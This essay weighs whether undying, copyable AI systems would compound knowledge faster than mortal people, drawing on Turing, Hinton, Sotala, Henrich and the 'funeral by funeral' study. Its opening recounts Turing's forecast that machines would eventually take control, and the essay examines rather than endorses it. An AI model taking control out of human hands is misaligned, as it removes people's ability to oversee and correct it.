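# Whether Machines That Do Not Die Can Compound Intelligence, and What Hardware and Upkeep Allow

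## The claim, and the difference between lasting, accumulating and compounding

In about 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing gave a radio talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, disputing the common view that nobody can make a machine think for them. He asked his listeners to assume that thinking machines were possible and to consider the consequences. He thought such machines would soon surpass human powers. "There would be no question of the machines dying", he said, and they could sharpen their wits by talking with each other. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage.

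The programme was The '51 Society, which the BBC made in Manchester. Each week a guest gave a talk and a panel discussed it, according to the editor's introduction to *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory (c.1951)*. The Turing archive at King's College, Cambridge, dates its typescripts of the work only to "c. 1951". Historians still disagree about how much Turing was joking.

He gave no argument for the point about death, but one is easy to supply. People die, and their replacements start from nothing and need twenty years of schooling to reach roughly where the last generation stood. A machine that never died would not have to start over. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, now makes the case more fully. Others think that knowledge grows partly because new minds replace old ones, or that hardware wear and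 upkeep set the real limit.

Turing borrowed his picture of machines in control from *Erewhon*, a novel by the Victorian writer Samuel Butler, but Butler did not think machines were deathless. The novel grew out of his 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, reprinted in the collection *Canterbury Pieces*. In the letter, machines fall sick, call in human physicians, and die, and people make new machines from the corpses. Butler adds that until machines can reproduce, they depend on people for the survival of their kind. The letter is mock-solemn and ends by calling for the destruction of every machine on earth, so it is hardly a forecast, but Butler did recognise that machines need upkeep. Turing's lecture also provides for upkeep, with a mechanic standing by to keep the machine in running order while a schoolmaster teaches it.

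### What a machine's knowledge consists of

Turing imagined the machine's memory as a chronological list of everything said to it, everything it had said, and every move in the games it had played. Indexes to the list would let the machine look up what it had done in similar situations and whether the outcome was good or bad. Such a machine keeps learning, and its list keeps growing, for as long as it runs.

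Today's systems mostly work differently. A neural network is a large web of simple arithmetical steps, and what it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers attached to the connections between those steps. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) says that weights determine how strongly different inputs influence the output. During training, a program runs examples through the network, measures how far the output falls short, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many times. Then training stops and people put the network to use, a stage engineers call inference. In ordinary use the weights stay the same, no matter how many questions a language model answers.

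A running copy of a model is an instance, and many instances can run the same weights at once, but "instance" can mean more than one thing. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) is a philosophical paper on which part of a language model would count as a mind if any did. It distinguishes the model itself (its design plus its weights) from a physical instance, which is a particular piece of hardware running the model, and a virtual instance, which is the model taking part in one conversation wherever the computing happens. Physical and virtual instances often don't correspond one to one. One conversation can pass through servers in New York, Texas and California in turn, and one chip can handle many conversations in parallel.

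A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's state. According to *LLMTailor* (2026), a paper on reducing checkpoint overhead, a training checkpoint has to contain the weights, the optimizer's parameters (roughly, values the training program keeps to work out how to adjust each weight) and some further bookkeeping. When a machine fails, engineers load the latest checkpoint on working hardware and lose only the work done since it was saved. The same paper cites figures for checkpointing overhead of 12% of total training time, and as much as 43% in bad cases. Turing's lecture describes an early version of the idea, in which a mechanic who suspects that the machine has been working incorrectly may put it back to an earlier position and ask the schoolmaster to repeat the lessons from there.

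### Three things that can end

"The machine dies" can mean several things, and some matter much more than others.

When a chip burns out or a disk stops turning, the owner loses equipment but no knowledge, as long as another copy of the weights exists.

A running instance ends when the conversation is over or somebody stops the program. Its working state then disappears, and that state is larger than one might expect. Beckmann and Butlin count 64,000 separate links back to earlier positions for each prediction at the 101st word-piece of a conversation in Llama 3 70B, a Meta language model that is small by current standards. But anyone who kept the transcript and the weights can rebuild the state by running the transcript through the model again, so only what nobody saved is lost for good.

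The stored knowledge ends only when the last usable copy of the weights is gone, or when nothing is left that can run them.

A company can retire an AI model without destroying what the model has learned. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says it has to retire old ones because the cost and complexity of offering them rise roughly in proportion to their number. But its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it running for paying users, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Other retired models stop answering, though their weights remain in storage. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* relays other readers' concern that the guarantee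 would end if the company did, and suggests that Anthropic could arrange for someone else to take over preserving the weights.

Which of these endings would count as the death of a mind is a separate dispute. The philosopher David Chalmers holds in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that a user's partner in conversation is something bound to the memory of that one conversation, rather than the abstract model or the hardware. If he is right, minds of a sort are constantly ending in data centres. This hardly matters for the growth of knowledge, since the weights remain afterwards.

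When a person dies, the brain, the stream of thought and the knowledge stored in the brain are lost together, because the thought runs only on that brain and nobody can read the knowledge out and load it into another head. People pass on knowledge more slowly, by teaching, writing things down, and building institutions (schools, workshops, laboratories, professional bodies) that outlive their members and keep a practice going. Much survives this way, and the main loss is skill that nobody put into words. A violin maker's sense of when a plate of wood is thin enough, for example, disappears if no apprentice works with the maker for long enough. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, a regular on the panel of The '51 Society, later became known for his account of this kind of knowledge, which he called tacit. Machines have a real advantage over people here, because copying a model's weights transfers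 its tacit knowledge along with everything else, and the copier does not need to understand what the weights contain.

### Lasting, accumulating, compounding

If machines do not die, their intelligence will not necessarily grow far beyond ours. The argument that they will eventually take control involves three different claims, and people who find it persuasive often slip from one to the next.

The weakest claim is that machine knowledge lasts, so what a system has learned today will still be available in fifty years. A stronger claim is that it accumulates, meaning that additions exceed losses and the stock grows. The strongest is that it compounds, meaning that the existing stock speeds up further additions enough to keep the growth rate from falling. An economy that grows 3% a year for a century is compounding. A library that buys a thousand books a year only accumulates, because its growth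 rate falls from 10% when it holds 10,000 books to 0.1% when it holds a million.

Lasting does not ensure accumulation, and accumulation does not ensure compounding. A vault of retired weights lasts but does not grow. Every mathematician alive in 1800 is dead, yet mathematics is vastly larger than it was then, so a body of knowledge can accumulate even though none of the minds that carry it lasts. Individual immortality is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for accumulation. Turing's machine, with its ever-longer list, would accumulate by design, but a network whose weights stay fixed after training needs some further mechanism to do so.

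### A simple model

The equation below helps show the difference between accumulating and compounding. Economists use similar equations to study growth, but the numbers here are invented for illustration.

dK/dt = aK^φ − δK

K is the stock of knowledge, and dK/dt is how much it changes per year. The constant a is the rate of discovery, which covers factors such as the number and skill of researchers. The loss rate δ is the share of the stock that disappears each year through death, decay or carelessness. The exponent φ measures feedback, or how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ is 0, existing knowledge doesn't affect the pace of discovery. If φ is 1, doubling the knowledge doubles the pace. If φ is negative, each discovery makes the next one harder.

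Suppose first that φ is below 1, say 0.5, and that a = 1. Discoveries then grow with the square root of the stock, while losses are a fixed share of it. Quadrupling the stock doubles discoveries but quadruples losses, so losses eventually catch up. With δ at 5%, this happens at K = 400, where the year's 20 discoveries (the square root of 400) replace the 20 lost (5% of 400). If δ is halved to 2.5%, the stock settles at 1,600, with 40 gained and 40 lost each year.

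If nothing is lost, the equation becomes dK/dt = √K, and a stock that starts near zero grows as K = (t/2)². The stock grows without limit, but its growth rate is 2/t, which falls from 20% a year after ten years to 2% after a hundred and 0.4% after five hundred. Each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before.

| Yearly loss (δ) | K after 10 years | After 100 years | After 500 years | Settles at |
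|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 337 | 400 | 400 |
| 2.5% | 22 | 815 | 1,594 | 1,600 |
| none | 25 | 2,500 | 62,500 | no limit |

Removing loss therefore does not by itself produce compounding, but it still matters. With identical researchers, the lossless stock is more than 150 times the size of the one that loses 5% a year by year 500. In this model, minds that forget nothing would eventually know more than minds that forget, even without compounding. The model does not support the speed of Turing's forecast, however. He thought that the machines would not take long to pull ahead, but after ten years the lossless stock is 25 and the other is 20. Overtaking quickly would require something else, most plausibly a much larger value of a.

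When φ equals 1, the stock of knowledge grows at the constant rate a − δ, so abolishing loss permanently raises the growth rate. If a is 7% and δ is 5%, growth rises from 2% to 7% a year. If a is 4% and δ is still 5%, a stock that was shrinking by 1% a year grows by 4% instead. This is the strongest case for the importance of not dying, but even here the compounding comes from the feedback, and loss only subtracts from it.

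When φ is above 1, the growth rate rises as the stock grows. Take φ = 2, a = 0.001 and δ = 5%. Below K = 50, losses exceed gains and the stock shrinks toward zero, so loss can stop the process from ever starting. At exactly 50 the stock stays constant, and above 50 it grows faster and faster. Without losses, a stock of 50 would reach infinity in 20 years. The equation would stop describing anything real before then, because energy, materials or something else it leaves out would run short.

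The answer therefore depends entirely on φ, which describes how discovery works. We cannot infer φ from whether the discoverers die, so it has to be measured in each field, and it may differ between machines and people.

The model is crude in two ways that affect the argument. It treats all loss alike, although immortality would remove only some of it, because a perfectly preserved set of weights still goes out of date as the world changes. It also holds *a* constant, which is probably the bigger omission. If *a* grows by 10% a year, say because the number of researchers does, and φ = 0.5, the stock eventually grows by about 20% a year whatever the rate of loss. Death also keeps *a* down, because each new generation must spend its first decades learning what others already knew and makes no discoveries in the meantime. A copied network doesn't have to relearn any of this. Hinton's further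 claim that copies can pool what each has learned is about *a* at least as much as δ.

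## The view that minds which can be copied and restored will outgrow mortal ones

Digital computers keep a program separate from the machine that runs it. Manufacturers build every processor of a given type to carry out the same instructions in the same way, so a set of weights that works on one will work on the next. Hinton (2023) starts his case from this separation in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the abstract of a lecture at MIT, where he wrote that running the same model on different hardware "makes the model immortal". This requires high energy use and very precise manufacture.

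### Mortal and immortal computation

Hinton contrasts this with a machine that would learn to exploit the peculiarities of its own parts. Analog hardware represents numbers by physical quantities such as voltages, and no two pieces of it behave quite alike. A learning procedure could adjust the connection strengths until one circuit gave the right answers, without anybody knowing how that circuit differed from its neighbours. But the same strengths would give wrong answers in another circuit. Hinton calls this mortal computation because the learned knowledge dies with the hardware. A younger machine could still learn by imitating an older one's outputs, but the abstract in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) calls this "a slow and painful process". Brains have the same limitation, since one person's connection strengths suit only that person's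 neurons.

Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, defines a computation as immortal if it consists entirely of basic operations from a reference set, such as a processor's instruction set, and as mortal otherwise. Kleiner also finds two readings of Hinton's idea. A mortal computation might be an ordinary computation whose details no outside programmer knows, or it might use physical features of the hardware that ordinary computation cannot capture. If the first reading is right, mortality is a practical matter, and a good enough scan of a brain could in principle preserve the brain's knowledge, though nobody can make such a scan today.

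Hinton has stated this argument more boldly over time. According to the abstract for his June 2025 talk, in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, digital minds have "two huge advantages over us". They can survive the total destruction of their hardware as long as somebody has stored the connection strengths, and copies can share what they learn by averaging their weights. In January 2026 he told an audience at Queen's University in Canada that many churches claim to do resurrection "but we can actually do it", according to the summary in Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026).

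Other writers have added to the two advantages he described. The combined case has four parts: restoring a mind from a saved copy, copying a trained mind instead of educating a new one, keeping skills that nobody can put into words, and pooling what many copies learn.

### What a saved copy allows

When a researcher dies in mid-career, someone else has to take over the work. With a digital researcher, engineers would load the last checkpoint and carry on. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) describes stranger uses of this ability for any mind that runs on a computer, including the hypothetical "upload", a human mind moved into software. The operator of an upload could save it while it was rested and keen, run it until it tired, then delete it and start again from the rested version. A person who volunteers for experimental brain surgery has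 no earlier version to go back to, but a digital mind could make thousands of copies of itself, try a different modification on each, test them all for a long time and delete the ones that came out worse.

However, the rested copy has also forgotten the day's work. Restoring a saved state preserves the knowledge it held without adding to it, and loses everything learned since unless the tired copy left notes or somebody found a way to merge its learning into the fresh one.

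Copying a trained mind is a much bigger departure from human life. Sotala notes that a child takes nine months to gestate and then close to two or even three decades to become productive, and he cites an estimate of $216,000 to $252,000 for raising an American child to 18. Another copy of a digital mind costs only the hardware to run it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), imagines Google with a million AI engineers, each the equal of Jeff Dean or Noam Shazeer, two of its most admired programmers. Google could spread the cost of training over all the copies, so it could afford to spend far more than would make sense for one person. If training one superb engineer cost a billion dollars, a million copies would bring that down to $1,000 each, less than 1% of the estimate Sotala cites for raising a child.

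Whole teams could be copied too. Patel cites the essayist Gwern Branwen, who asked why excellent companies don't clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen's answer is that companies consist of people, who can't be copied, so a company can't reliably reproduce its culture even from one decade to the next. A firm made of software could reproduce its culture by copying its workers. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed duplicability and memory sharing among the advantages of software minds. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, write of the "vast collective benefits" that mass-produced digital minds could have.

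One might object that companies, churches and universities already outlive their members and think on a larger scale than any person. Sotala considers a version of this objection, which he credits to Bach, that AI would make organisations more powerful but would not change what kind of thing they are. He replies that an organisation can add people but cannot redesign how they think, and that organisations become less efficient as they grow and are prone to capture by small groups inside them. This seems right, but it assumes that a million copies would avoid the same problems, and Sotala himself says that uploads might cooperate no better than people do.

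A harder limit on copying comes from work that has to happen in order. Sotala quotes Amdahl's law, a formula for how much faster a program runs on many processors, and it fits researchers equally well:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

Here f is the share of the work that can be done in parallel and n is the number of processors, in this case copies. If 95% of a project can be done in parallel, 10,000 copies finish it about 20 times faster, and adding more copies cannot raise the speedup above 20. A drug trial that must follow patients for three years takes three years however many copies work on it. The standard reply, which Sotala also gives, is that people with more processors usually take on bigger problems instead of solving the old ones faster. Patel's copied teams likewise work on a thousand different projects. This reply is good when there are a thousand projects worth doing, but weaker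 when all of the work depends on a single experiment.

Copying also transfers skills that nobody can put into words, so Patel's copied engineers would have the originals' judgment, along with any bad habits.

Sotala also suggests that digital minds could share a single skill as a self-contained module, so that once one mind had mastered something, all the others would have it. This is much more speculative. Cutting out one skill requires knowing where it is, and in a neural network the weights that serve one skill usually serve others as well. Sotala says that most of the advantages on his list depend on digital minds being easy to understand and modify. Copying a whole mind is one of the few that don't, and it needs only enough hardware. Even then, some skills may not transfer. If a robot has learned to allow for the looseness in its own left wrist, another robot with a tighter wrist will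 have to learn again, so this knowledge is mortal in Hinton's sense even though the weights are digital.

### How copies pool what they learn

Pooling is the mechanism Hinton cares about most. He had long assumed that making AI more like the brain would make it smarter, but later concluded that digital systems had something "much better than our brains", as he said on the Big Technology podcast in 2026 (CEOInterviews, *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*).

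The procedure begins with many identical copies of one network. Each copy receives different data, and a program calculates how that copy's weights should change to fit it. The copies then send each other these changes, and every copy applies the average. For example, if a weight is 0.50 in three copies and the calculated changes are +0.04, −0.01 and +0.03, the average is +0.02, so the weight becomes 0.52 in all three. The same thing happens to every other weight, after which the copies are identical again and ready for more data.

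In symbols, with n copies, each round replaces the weights w by

w − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)/n

where gᵢ is the gradient that copy i computes (a list giving, for every weight, how fast the error on that copy's data rises as the weight increases) and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The average of the gradients is also the gradient of the average error over all the data together. If every copy contributes equally and they average at every step, the outcome is therefore exactly what a single learner would have reached after looking at all the data at once. In this form pooling is a way for one mind to read in many places at the same time.

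Companies already train large models like this, by splitting each batch of text among many processors that hold the same weights, which is a large part of why the models know so much. According to Stellar Moments' summary of another lecture from January 2026, Hinton says that GPT-5 has only about 1% as many connections as a human brain but knows thousands of times more. He compares the process to a thousand people attending a university with a thousand courses. Each person takes one course, they share weights as they go, and after a few years they all know the material from every course.

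### What the ten billion sentences measure

Hinton compares message sizes to show how much less information people share than copies of a neural network do. A sentence carries roughly 100 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. In a passage from the same podcast, transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says that copies of a network with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits when they average their changes, or about one bit per connection.

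At 100 bits per sentence, a trillion bits is 10 billion sentences. Someone who spoke one sentence every five seconds, day and night, would need 50 billion seconds, or about 1,600 years, to say them all. Hinton's own multiples vary a lot. In the Bristol abstract, digital minds are "millions of times" more efficient than people at sharing information. The figure is "billions of times" in the Queen's lecture and ten million in the other lecture of January 2026. The multiples differ partly because he has exchanges of different sizes in mind. He bases the factor of ten million on a billion bits instead of a trillion, and a speaker could get through a billion bits in about a year and seven months.

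The arithmetic is correct, but it measures the size of a message, not how much the recipient learns from it. Suppose one copy reads a book of 100,000 words. At Hinton's figure of about six bits a word, the book contains 600,000 bits. The resulting weight change is a trillion bits long, more than a million times the length of the book. Yet it can't contain more new information than the book, because any other copy with the same weights could have read the book and computed the same change. Over a connection that carries a billion bits a second, the book would take less than a thousandth of a second to send, and the weight change about 17 minutes.

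When one copy studies something, the others receive the result without doing the study, which no human student can do. The size of this advantage depends on the number of copies, not the number of weights. In Hinton's university, each student ends up with a thousand courses for the effort of one, which is a thousandfold gain. With 10,000 copies, each can have at most 10,000 times the experience it would have had alone, which is still enormous but a million times smaller than 10 billion.

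The comparison is also a bit unfair to people. A 100-bit sentence can change what a listener believes about many things because the listener already knows so much. A driver who hears that the bridge is out will rethink the route, the arrival time and any dinner plans. An author can also reach a million readers with one sentence. Patel, who expects AI copies to communicate mostly without words, wonders in a footnote whether firms would still want to keep a narrow channel, since having to be brief forces the sender to compress information into insight.

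Hinton could answer most of this while conceding little. A book holds only what its author managed to write down, and reading a surgery textbook does not make anyone a surgeon. Weight changes also carry what a copy has learned from practice, such as a robot's attempts to grip a wet glass, and recordings of those attempts would be much more data to send than any book. Bandwidth therefore matters when the experience is rich, but much less when copies are reading text that all of them could have read.

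### Drift, conflict and shared mistakes

Averaging works only while the copies' weights remain close. Suppose a toy network multiplies its input by one weight and then by a second. In one copy the weights are 2 and 2, and in another they are −2 and −2, so both copies multiply their input by 4. Averaging their weights gives 0 and 0, and the merged network always outputs 0. Real networks have far more ways to do the same job with different weights, and copies that learn separately for long enough may settle on different ones. Networks with different designs can't be averaged at all, because their weights don't correspond.

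The usual remedy is to start from the same weights and average often. Where that isn't possible, one network can still teach another through its outputs, a method called distillation. A language model produces a probability for each of about 32,000 possible next word-pieces, and a student model can learn from the whole list instead of just the right answer. In the Queen's lecture, Hinton explains that even very small probabilities carry information, such as that a BMW is much more like a garbage truck than like a carrot. Distillation doesn't need matching weights, but the student model still has to be trained, which removes part of the advantage over human teaching. Patel expects future systems to go beyond averaging and use written summaries, shared internal representations and "surgical modification of the weights". He gives his essay a 25% chance of being roughly right about how such firms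 will work.

The Korean OhmyNews column *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?") attacks the pooling argument most directly. It objects to Hinton's statement that copies "can share what they know instantly", as if one of 10,000 people learned something and the rest automatically knew it. The column says that today's chatbots mostly don't change their weights while people are using them. It adds that processors round numbers slightly differently, so copies on different hardware do not do exactly the same thing, and that one server's data may call for raising a weight while another's calls for lowering it.

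The rounding objection seems weak. Pooling doesn't need copies to agree to the last digit, and sending every copy the same averaged weights removes any small differences between them. Opposite signals are also normal in training, and averaging them finds the change that reduces the error over all the data. That works if the copies are learning grammar, but not if each is learning the habits of a different customer, because the average may match no actual customer. The point about today's chatbots is the serious one. Pooling has worked in training, on data that engineers collect and feed in, but Hinton's picture of 10,000 agents that go out into the world and merge their different experiences requires more than that.

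Copies of one mind are also likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose that many judges each estimate some quantity, that each judge's error has a typical size of σ, and that the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of their average is then

σ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If judges' errors are independent, their correlation ρ is 0, and averaging 10,000 judgments cuts the error to 1% of one judge's. If ρ is 0.2, the error never falls below about 45% of one judge's, however many judges there are, and 10,000 judges are about as accurate as five independent ones. The 0.2 is only an illustration, and copies with the same weights looking at the same evidence would presumably do much worse.

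This counts against Patel's point, drawn from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, that larger populations come up with more new ideas. Henrich was writing about people, who differ from each other. A million copies of the best engineer at Google might differ very little.

To reduce shared errors, whoever runs the copies can give them different data, instructions and specialities, and Patel expects his firms to do so. Human experts, who went to the same few universities, also share plenty of errors. Most importantly, real-world failures, such as a bridge falling down or a product not selling, reveal mistakes that colleagues don't notice. Patel relies on this when he argues that a firm's internal planning must be checked against profits and losses, because a very large firm that mostly consulted itself could drift away from what customers want. So copies can find out that they are wrong, provided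 that somebody tests their conclusions against something other than more copies.

### Not dying without copying, and copying without lasting

Discussions of immortality tend to conflate long life with the ability to be copied, though a mind could have either without the other. A person who never aged still could not be copied. If an owner deleted a program every Friday, its skills would carry on as long as somebody copied the weights on Thursday. Sotala describes uploads that accept deletion calmly because other copies will survive. He calls a group of them a "superorganism", which keeps its shared knowledge as members come and go.

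A person who never ages gets very little from the four mechanisms. Nobody can copy her or restore her after a plane crash, and she shares what she knows by talking, as everyone else does. She keeps her unspoken skills, but only for herself. Even surviving the destruction of hardware, which Hinton offers as the mark of digital immortality, is a benefit of copying, because it requires a second copy of the weights elsewhere.

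Not dying reduces the need for education, and the gain can be roughly estimated. If people study until they are 20, work until 65 and die at 80, they spend 56% of their lives working. In a population that never aged and needed no newcomers, this share would approach 100%, so the same number of people would do about 1.8 times as much work. The gain rises as the frontier of knowledge takes longer to reach. If training lasted until 30, they would do about 2.3 times as much. A worker with 300 years of experience might also be much better at the job, or much more resistant to new ideas. The gain from not dying happens only once, whereas copying can keep adding workers until hardware or useful work runs out.

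We can make the same comparison over time using the simple model of knowledge growth with φ = 0.5. We generously assume that copying raises the rate of discovery *a* from 1 to 10, but that the copyable minds still lose 5% of their knowledge each year. The uncopied minds lose nothing.

| | K after 10 years | After 100 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncopied, 5% yearly loss | 20 | 337 | 400 |
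| Uncopied, no loss | 25 | 2,500 | 62,500 |
| Copied (*a* = 10), 5% yearly loss | 1,957 | 33,703 | 40,000 |

The forgetful copies are far ahead after a decade and stay ahead for about 400 years, until the minds that lose nothing overtake them. If Turing was right that machines would soon surpass people, copying and pooling would be the cause, and the absence of death would matter mainly several centuries later. The tenfold figure is a guess, though. Reaching it takes more than ten times as many copies if some of the work must be done in sequence or the copies keep having the same idea, and no number of copies would be enough in a field where nearly everything depends on slow experiments.

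## The view that replacing the old helps knowledge grow

Turing and Hinton both treat death only as a loss. Some writers doubt that the loss is large, because most human knowledge already survives the people who discover it. Others think death also does some good, because successors drop some of their predecessors' mistakes.

### Knowledge that already outlives people

François Chollet, who created the Keras neural network library, published *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* in November 2017. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical runaway process in which a machine designs a smarter machine, which designs a smarter one still. In a summary that Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet writes that a brain is one part of a larger system that includes a body, other people and a culture. He argues that most human intelligence is held by civilisation rather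 than by individual brains, and that people are currently limited more by their environment than by their brains.

Chollet accepts that problem-solving can improve itself. In an interview clip, AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he says that this usually doesn't lead to an explosion, because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. One such bottleneck is slow experiments, which limit what extra copies of a researcher can achieve.

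The science fiction writer Ted Chiang reached a similar conclusion in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (2021), an essay for *The New Yorker*. He opens with St Anselm's attempt to prove that God exists from the definition of God, and suggests that people argue for superintelligence in much the same way. One of his examples is an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to make them run faster. Running it on its own code produces a faster compiler, but running it again gains nothing more. In the passage that de Vries quotes in *Until Its Time Comes*, Chiang thinks that recursive self-improvement does happen, but "at the level of human civilization as a whole". People invent tools for thinking, such as numerals, and later people use them to invent others.

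If this is right, making one mind immortal adds little, because most of the knowledge was never in that mind. This is a good objection to Turing's remark taken by itself, but a much weaker one to Hinton's argument. Chiang attributes progress to a large population whose members share their tools, and a million copies that pool what they learn would be such a population, with unusually good sharing.

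The argument also depends on civilisation keeping the knowledge it has. Knowledge in books mostly survives, but skills are less secure because each generation has to learn them again.

### Skills that each generation must copy

The best-known example of a society losing skills comes from Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from the Australian mainland more than 10,000 years ago. Early Tasmanians made bone tools and caught fish, but the islanders had stopped doing both by the time Europeans arrived. Joseph Henrich argued in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) that the island had too few people, perhaps 4,000, to maintain its most difficult skills.

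In Henrich's model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled member of the last one. Most copies turn out worse than the original. A few turn out better, through luck or a useful mistake, and the best of them becomes the model for the next generation. The average skill then changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where α is how far the most common result falls short of the original, β is how widely the results vary, and N is the number of learners. A bigger population helps because it contains more lucky copies. The gains and losses balance when N equals e raised to the power (α/β − 0.577). For a skill with α/β of 7, that is about 620 people. For a harder skill with a ratio of 9, it is about 4,600. A population of 4,000 would therefore keep improving at the first skill while it slowly lost the second. (These two ratios are only illustrations.)

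Critics dispute both the history and the model. The anthropologist Dwight Read replied in 2006 that the Tasmanians' tools were adequate for where they lived, and that tool complexity among hunter-gatherers depends more on environmental risk than on population size. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that the evidence for a link with population size was poor, and that people don't learn by finding the best practitioner in the whole population and copying them. The timing also fits the model poorly, because Tasmanians seem to have stopped fishing only about 4,000 years ago, thousands of years after the island became isolated. They may have just found better things to eat.

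So Tasmania is shaky evidence that small populations forget. Henrich's model is still useful here because it shows that death erodes a skill only by forcing people to copy it again. A population whose members never died could keep its best toolmaker, and software can copy the toolmaker exactly, which makes α zero. But exact copying also makes β zero, and the formula then gives no change, because faulty copying is the model's only source of improvement as well as of loss. A society of perfect copies would stay at its starting level of skill unless it had some other way of producing variation.

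### The climb to the frontier

Even if all existing knowledge is preserved, newcomers have to learn it. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this the burden of knowledge. As a field grows, each new researcher has more to learn before they can discover anything new. Researchers can study for longer or learn a narrower part of the field, but those who specialize this way need colleagues who know the rest.

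To test this, Jones collected the ages of about 55,000 inventors and linked them to their patents. He found that age at first invention, specialisation and team size had all risen over time. In *The burden of knowledge and the 'death of the Renaissance man'* (2009), he uses the theory to explain why productivity did not grow faster over the twentieth century despite an enormous increase in research effort, and he draws a gloomy implication for long-run growth.

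According to the abstract that Klein (2009) reprints in *Ben Jones on the Burden of Knowledge*, Jones found that inventors in deeper fields specialise more and work in larger teams but, oddly, make their first invention at about the same age as inventors in other fields. People in difficult fields apparently learn less of their field instead of studying for much longer. Mortality would then hold back knowledge partly by narrowing what each person learns, and years of schooling would understate its effect.

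The advantage of not having to retrain anyone therefore grows over time. If the age at which researchers are ready to contribute rose from 25 by half a year per decade, it would reach 35 after two centuries, and a career ending at 65 would last 30 years instead of 40. A researcher who had stayed at the frontier throughout would not lose those ten years.

This seems to be the best human evidence for Turing's view, and it also weakens the argument from civilisation. Chollet and Chiang are right that knowledge survives in libraries and institutions, but each generation has to learn it again before using it to produce anything new.

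A long life helps only if the person stays productive. Great scientific work typically peaks in middle age, although the average age at which scientists make great contributions has risen substantially since the early twentieth century (Jones, Reedy and Weinberg, 2014, *Age and scientific genius*). Whether digital minds escape the decline in output after the peak depends on its cause. They do if the cause is the ageing of the body, but they may not if it is something about having thought in one way for forty years.

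### Planck's principle

The physicist Max Planck wrote in his autobiography that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up used to the idea, not because the opponents are convinced. The economist Paul Samuelson later shortened this to science progressing funeral by funeral. If Planck was right, a community of undying scientists would be stuck with whatever its founders believed.

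Studies of whether older scientists resist new theories don't support Planck very well. David Hull and colleagues found in 1978 that age made only a small difference to how readily scientists accepted evolution after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. Peter Messeri found in 1988 that older geologists had accepted plate tectonics sooner than younger ones.

Stubbornness may depend more on the ideas than on the age of the person who holds them. The microbiologist Ludwik Fleck, whom *Science and prizes* quotes, wrote that a complete and closed system of opinions "offers enduring resistance to anything that contradicts it". That would be a problem for machines that do not die, since a program can hold such a system too.

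### What happens when a star scientist dies

Planck was thinking of scientific revolutions, which are rare. In ordinary science, an eminent researcher might slow a field down by dominating it, even without being wrong about anything. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) looked for this effect in the academic life sciences. They identified 452 eminent researchers who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61.

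To define each field, the researchers took the papers on which the star was the last author (in biology, usually the head of the laboratory) in the five years before death. For each paper, an algorithm used keywords, titles and abstracts to find the others closest to it in subject. It ignored who had cited or worked with whom, so a paper was not included merely because its author was close to the star. This produced 3,076 small subfields. The researchers matched them with 31,142 similar subfields around stars who had not died, and compared how publication changed in the two groups.

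After a star died, papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison fields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the total rose by about 5%, though this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. Both effects grew over the following years, and the rise in outsiders' work appeared whether the death was sudden or expected.

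The outsiders' papers were good, at least as measured by citations. The number of their papers in the most-cited 1% rose by about 38%, while the number in the least-cited quarter did not detectably change. The outsiders worked on the subfield's central questions, but they cited newer work and mostly did not cite the star's.

The overall result fits Planck's view, but the details fit it less well. The newcomers were mostly established scientists from other fields, and only about 1% of the papers came from authors publishing for the first time. Judging by a measure based on later citations, the newcomers also didn't overturn what the field believed. Most of the effect came from stars who died younger. If scientists became more of an obstacle as they aged, the effect should be larger for stars who died older, although those stars may already have given up some control over their fields.

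The stars don't seem to have kept people out deliberately. Only three of the 452 sat on the panels that review applications to the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder, in the five years before they died, and another three edited journals. Outsiders apparently preferred not to compete with somebody so far ahead. After the death, outsiders' papers rose by about 18% where the star had raised an above-average amount of money, and by about 1% where the star had raised less. Growth was weaker where the star's former collaborators sat on funding panels, so allies may have kept outsiders out after the death, but this comparison only shows a correlation.

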